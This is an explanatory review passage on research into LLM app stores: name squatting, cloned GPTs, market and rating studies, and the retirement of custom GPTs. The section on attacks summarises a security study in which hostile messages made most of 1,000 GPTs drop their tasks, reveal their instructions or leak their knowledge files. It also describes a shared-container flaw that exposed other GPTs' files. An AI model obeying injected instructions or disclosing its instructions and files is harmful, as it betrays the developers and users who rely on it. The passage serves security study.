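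They then adapted the tool for LLM apps and called it LLMappCrazy. It has 14 ways of changing a name, including adding an emoji or a word such as "pro". For the same ten GPTs, it generated 14,520 variations and returned 206 candidates, about seven times as many as AppCrazy. However, 106 of them resembled the name of one GPT, "Python", and may not be imitations, since anyone making a coding assistant might use the name of that programming language. The clearest brand name of the ten was Canva, a design service, for which AppCrazy found one imitator and LLMappCrazy found two.

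The same difficulty affected the larger search of the 1,000 top-ranked GPTs. The most duplicated name was "Prompt Engineer", which 214 other apps shared, followed by "Translator" with 154. These names describe a job, so two developers can easily choose the same one independently. After Xie and colleagues removed very common names by hand, 654 names and 2,871 squatting apps remained.

They acknowledge that stores allow duplicate names and that many developers choose names casually, so they combined evidence from names and text. They found 227 apps that closely resembled others in name, description and instructions at once. This is far fewer than the headline figures, but much stronger evidence of deliberate imitation.

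### Copied text

To find clones, Xie and colleagues first looked for identical descriptions or instructions. For near-copies of instructions they used the Levenshtein distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They converted it into a similarity score,

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{L},$$

where $L$ is the length of the longer text, and set the threshold at 0.95. If the instructions are 500 characters long, a copy with 20 changed characters scores 0.96 and counts as a clone. A copy with 30 changed characters scores 0.94 and escapes. The measure catches someone who fixes a few words but misses anyone who rewrites a sentence.

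They therefore added a second measure based on BERT, a language model that can turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The threshold was again 0.95. BERT's input limit restricted the measure to short instructions of about 50 to 512 characters, which left 12,048 apps. The measure flagged 2,113 of them, including 1,705 from FlowGPT.

Most of the 9,575 cloning apps they report in the November 2024 version seem to come from the search for identical text. In that search, 8,765 apps shared a description with another app, but only 1,058 shared instructions and 209 shared both. Copying a one-line description is not the same as copying what an app does, which is how Xie and colleagues define cloning. (They could not compare instructions for most apps, so the true overlap may be larger.)

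Similarity also does not show who copied whom. Xie and colleagues excluded variants by the same developer from their count of squatting apps, but they do not describe doing so for clones. They cite one cloning app's 27.5 million conversations as a sign of the danger to users, but an app that popular may well be the original.

### How many of the imitators broke the rules

In the November version, Xie and colleagues inspected random samples of 347 squatting and 370 cloning apps and found that 18.7% and 4.9%, respectively, broke usage policies. Of these 83 apps, about 70 encouraged users to produce inappropriate content, such as sexual or violent material. One linked to an unknown website, which raised suspicion of phishing, and three made fraudulent promises of a high win rate. The abstract describes the bad behaviour as "phishing, malware distribution, fake content dissemination, and aggressive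 ad injection", but the results do not include a confirmed case of malware.

Xie and colleagues presented the paper in the industry track of FSE, a software engineering conference, in June 2025. By then the two rates had almost swapped values.

| | November 2024 version | June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Squatting apps | 3,509 | 5,187 |
| Cloning apps | 9,575 | 13,325 |
| Squatting sample that broke policy | 18.7% of 347 | 4.7% of 358 |
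| Cloning sample that broke policy | 4.9% of 370 | 18.4% of 370 |

The earlier version most likely mislabelled its data. Its squatting sample contained 7 apps that encouraged rule-breaking, 1 with a suspicious link and 57 that promoted inappropriate content. The percentages that Xie and colleagues give for the later cloning sample match these counts almost exactly. A chart captioned "squatting" in the earlier version also has a counterpart captioned "similarity detection" in the later one. The 3,509 "squatting apps" were therefore probably clones, meaning apps with nearly identical instructions. The later rates are the better ones to cite.

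The later total of 13,325 clones probably counts some apps two or three times. It equals the earlier 9,575 plus the 1,637 apps flagged by Levenshtein distance and the 2,113 flagged by BERT, but those groups overlap. The BERT search included identical instructions and could also catch the same near-copies as the Levenshtein search.

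## Market research, new platforms and the retirement of custom GPTs, 2024 to 2026

Most of the research on the market for custom GPTs dates from the first half of 2024. Su and colleagues, a team that included all four of the roadmap's authors, studied how the GPT Store sorted its apps, which ones became popular and how easily users could attack them. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, described 334,348 custom GPTs from a web crawl that ended on 20 January, ten days after the store opened. (This Zhao is Benjamin Zhao of Macquarie University in Sydney, not the roadmap's Yanjie Zhao.)

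In *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tracked OpenAI's store and an independent catalogue for five months. They found that users' interest kept rising while creators' interest levelled off. The number of new GPTs in the crawl data peaked right after OpenAI announced the feature in November 2023, so probably many creators were just trying it out.

### A few apps with most of the users

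Only 28.5% of the GPTs in the crawl had more than ten conversations, while the top twelve accounted for about a third of all conversations. Twelve out of 334,348 GPTs is 0.0036%, not the 0.36% that Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar report, so use was even more concentrated than their paper suggests.

Only 3% of the GPTs had an action, but seven of the top twelve did. The researchers think the actions may have attracted the users. It is at least as likely that the users came first, because a company that can afford to run an outside service usually has customers already. A leak through one of those seven services would have affected far more users than the same leak in thousands of obscure GPTs.

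The crawl also found about 131,000 creators, ten of whom had each published more than 1,000 GPTs, probably too many for anyone to write and test by hand.

### Categories and ratings

The GPT Store had seven main categories and an eighth called "Other". Su and colleagues criticised it for having no category for health, travel or finance, and for naming one category "DALL·E", after OpenAI's image generator. Someone who wanted a picture would have to know the tool's name. Independent catalogues offered more choice, but the 48 categories on GPTStore.AI overlapped, so an exercise app could go under either "Fitness Coaching" or "Health & Wellness".

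Better categories would not have helped much unless creators used them. In the crawl data, 46% of GPTs had no category and another 26% were in "Other". GPTs App, the largest independent catalogue, left 72% of its entries uncategorised.

Ratings were even scarcer. About 91% of the GPTs in the crawl had none, and the rest averaged 4.13 out of 5. Su and colleagues complain that the store did not show users' ratings, but they also analyse average ratings from it, so the complaint was probably about written reviews or already out of date.

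They analyzed the 1,000 busiest GPTs in each of the eight categories, focusing on those with more than ten ratings. Across categories, the rank correlation between an app's number of conversations and its average rating ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, which indicates almost no relationship. In the top 500 GPTs, for example, image generators had the most conversations per app, about 128,000, and the lowest average rating, 3.61. Programming assistants had the highest rating, 4.19, with about 51,000 conversations per app.

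Apps with more conversations also tended to have more ratings, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.71. Su and colleagues see a cycle in which ratings and use increase each other. A simpler explanation is that apps with more users get more conversations and more ratings.

They also compared how recently developers had updated their apps, using the ratio

$$\text{update ratio} = \frac{\text{time since last update}}{\text{time since creation}}.$$

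An app made 100 days ago and last changed 25 days ago scores 0.25. The 100 busiest GPTs averaged between 0.25 and 0.55, depending on the category, and 100 little-used ones averaged between 0.83 and 0.96. Su and colleagues recommend frequent updates on this basis, but the ratio uses only the latest update, so it doesn't measure how often apps are updated. It also can't show whether updates attract users or developers update apps because people already use them. The second seems more plausible, since few people would keep improving an app that nobody uses.

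### Attacks and suspicious rankings

For the security part of the study, Su and colleagues chose 1,000 GPTs, giving priority to those that could analyse data, run code or handle files. They sent each one a series of hostile messages. The GPT dropped its task and followed the new orders in 946 cases, revealed its instructions in 920, broke its content restrictions in 773 and leaked its knowledge files in 412.

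The first figure may matter least, although it sounds the most alarming. In the example given, the user tells a GPT to reply "Yes, I agree!" to everything, which spoils only that user's conversation. The attack becomes dangerous when the instruction comes from someone else, for example in a document the user uploads.

The most serious discovery was a fault in the platform that developers could not guard against by writing better instructions. GPTs that one person opened at around the same time shared a single container, an isolated workspace on OpenAI's computers. When the researchers opened several GPTs with knowledge files and asked the last one to list its files, it listed the files of all of them. An attacker could therefore publish a deliberately weak GPT and use it to read the files of well-protected ones.

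The study also includes a small measurement of ranking fraud, which the group's two larger security studies left out. A GPT's position in search results depended partly on its number of conversations, so some creators ran scripts that sent messages to their own GPTs, and others formed groups to open each other's. Su and colleagues found two suspected cases among the 1,000 GPTs. One, Scientific Calculator, went from 0 to 25,000 conversations on 15 March 2024 and gained fewer than 50 reviews. The jump looks suspicious, but a conversation counter that had only just started working would produce the same result. Two cases in a hand-picked sample are also not enough to estimate how common ranking fraud was across the store.

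### Testing the apps instead of counting users

Since popularity is such a poor guide to quality, the apps themselves have to be tested. Wang and colleagues automated this with LaQual and tried it on AppBuilder, a store run by the Chinese search company Baidu. LaQual's filter for usage and features cut the results of a search for "lawyer" from 18 apps to six, and those of a search for a travel planning assistant from 32 to six.

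The filter divides an app's total usage by the number of quarters it has existed, then reduces the result by 1% for each quarter after the first. A travel planner with 60 conversations after a year scores 60 ÷ 4 × 0.99³, or about 14.6, and misses the threshold of 20 unless its views, favourites or copies reach it. A new planner with 20 conversations in its first month passes. This is a sensible way to give newcomers a chance, but the thresholds are very low for a store that is meant to have plenty of users.

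Picking six apps at random would have achieved the same reduction, so the size of the cut does not show that the selection was good. Three volunteers examined the 38 rejected apps and found inactive ones, thin designs and missing tools, but they looked at metadata, usage figures and configurations, which is largely what the filter had used. A stronger check would have tested the rejected apps with the same questions as the others.

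Wang and colleagues also describe "imbalanced engagement signals" in highly ranked but rejected apps that had single-digit page views and hundreds or thousands of conversations. Their legal shortlist includes an app with 271 views and 15,000 conversations. It may have had a few very active users, but it is odd that they don't discuss it, given their concern about manipulated rankings.

In the user study, 12 people looked for apps with both LaQual and AppBuilder's normal search. Half used LaQual first and half used AppBuilder first. They rated LaQual higher for comparing apps efficiently (5.45 against 3.30 on a seven-point scale) and for useful explanations (4.75 against 2.25). The second result is unsurprising because LaQual gave them a written report on each app's strengths and weaknesses and the store did not. They were also more confident in their final choice with LaQual, but by a smaller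 margin (5.05 against 4.40).

The paper may have misreported the number of participants. Twelve whole-number answers can't average exactly 5.45 or 3.30, but twenty can, and every average in the results fits twenty answers. The study measured what people thought of the two systems, not whether LaQual led them to better apps.

### A workshop and a move to open protocols

The roadmap offered no hypotheses to test. Two of its authors, Haoyu Wang and Yanjie Zhao, partly addressed this with a workshop in Trondheim, Norway, in June 2025. They organised it with John Grundy of Monash University and Xiapu Luo of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and Hou was publicity chair. The call for papers, LLMapp's *The 1st International Workshop on LLM App Store Analysis*, lists nine research questions.

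Several of these questions are more useful than a list of risks because their answers could be disappointing. One is how apps with custom instructions or knowledge files perform compared with the models they run on. A researcher could test the invented Lease Reader by putting the same fifty tenancy questions to the app and to plain ChatGPT, then having a lawyer mark the replies without knowing which system wrote them. If the scores were equal, the app would add little beyond its name. Others are whether the length of a description or the choice of model affects popularity, and whether users rate similar apps differently in different stores.

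Answering some of the questions still requires the stores' own data, and the last question, about what security vulnerabilities are common, is as open-ended as anything in the roadmap.

In March 2025 Hou, Zhao, Shenao Wang and Haoyu Wang also looked beyond the stores, posting a study of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. As in the roadmap, they were concerned about imitation, because an attacker can register a server under a name similar to that of a trusted one. An open standard has no single store manager, so it is unclear who would act on much of the roadmap's advice.

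### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI closed its store to new creators in stages, starting with personal accounts. Owners of these accounts, free or paid, can no longer create or publish GPTs. On 18 August 2026, a post on the company's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted this rule from a help article.

On 11 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) that it planned to retire custom GPTs and replace them with plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. According to the notes, affected Enterprise workspaces, the accounts of large organisations, could start migrating on 22 September. These workspaces could no longer create GPTs from 26 October.

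The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs*, workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 28 February 2027. The September notes had given 11 February for deferrals. Until the retirement date that applies to them, people can keep using existing GPTs and edit them if their plan allows it.

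The transition covers all ChatGPT plans. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the timetable for a public GPT depends on where its creator made it, not on the user's plan. Someone with a free account can therefore lose a GPT because of a deadline that applies to the company that made it.

This was OpenAI's second change of direction. When it launched the GPT Store, it was phasing out an earlier product, also called plugins, and Gizmodo quoted developers who thought the old plugins were better. Other companies have retired similar products or plan to. Microsoft removed custom GPTs and their data from its consumer assistant on 14 July 2024. Microsoft's *End of support for Copilot GPTs in Copilot Pro* advised owners to save a copy of their instructions elsewhere. Google will retire Gems, its customised versions of Gemini, from March 2027, according to Comms With AI's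 *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications staff.

### What moves to a plugin

*Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) and *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026), two guides from December, describe what the migration keeps. Both are based on OpenAI's FAQ.

| Part of a custom GPT | Moves to the plugin? |
|---|---|
| Published instructions | Yes |
| Knowledge files | Yes |
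| Connected apps | Yes |
| Actions | No, the developer has to rebuild them |
| Choice of model | No |
| Sharing settings | No, the plugin starts as private |
| Unpublished changes | No |

The loss of actions will probably hurt public GPTs most. A GPT could use either apps or actions but not both, and OpenAI warns that using apps could block publication in the GPT Store. Public GPTs that connected to outside services therefore mostly relied on actions. Seven of the twelve busiest public GPTs used them in January 2024.

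Users can't migrate a GPT that its developer has abandoned. In Enterprise workspaces, only the creator or an administrator can migrate one, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. Even if the developer migrates it, people who used the public version aren't guaranteed access to the plugin. A thread about this on OpenAI's forum had 112 replies by 18 November. Most custom GPTs had hardly any users in 2024, so most of the store will probably disappear without anyone migrating it.

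Zhao and colleagues recommended in the roadmap that stores help developers move apps between platforms. OpenAI's migration tool moves part of an app within OpenAI's own platform, but it does not transfer the connections or the audience, which are the hardest parts for a developer to replace.

Januschewsky writes that the retirement will make the GPTs' pages unreachable, so nobody will be able to repeat the 2024 measurements on the original apps. Researchers will have to rely on datasets such as GPTZoo, whose public version leaves out the instructions and knowledge files.

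Some of the risks should carry over to plugins, because instructions and knowledge files move with the app and can still be copied or leaked. A study of undeclared data collection, however, would have to examine connected apps instead of action schemas. Plugins may also be harder for researchers to access. Since October, OpenAI has let Enterprise administrators manage plugin marketplaces for their own workspaces and decide which roles can use each plugin. Developers can also list plugins publicly, but outside researchers cannot browse a company's internal catalogue.

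### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, one of the six stores in the group's security studies, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

In early December, a buyer won the Character.AI platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In its notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will keep running and that user data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

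None of the roadmap's twelve risks covers the closure or sale of a store. Its privacy advice focuses on what developers and outside services do with users' data, but at Character.AI, users' conversations became part of what the platform could sell.
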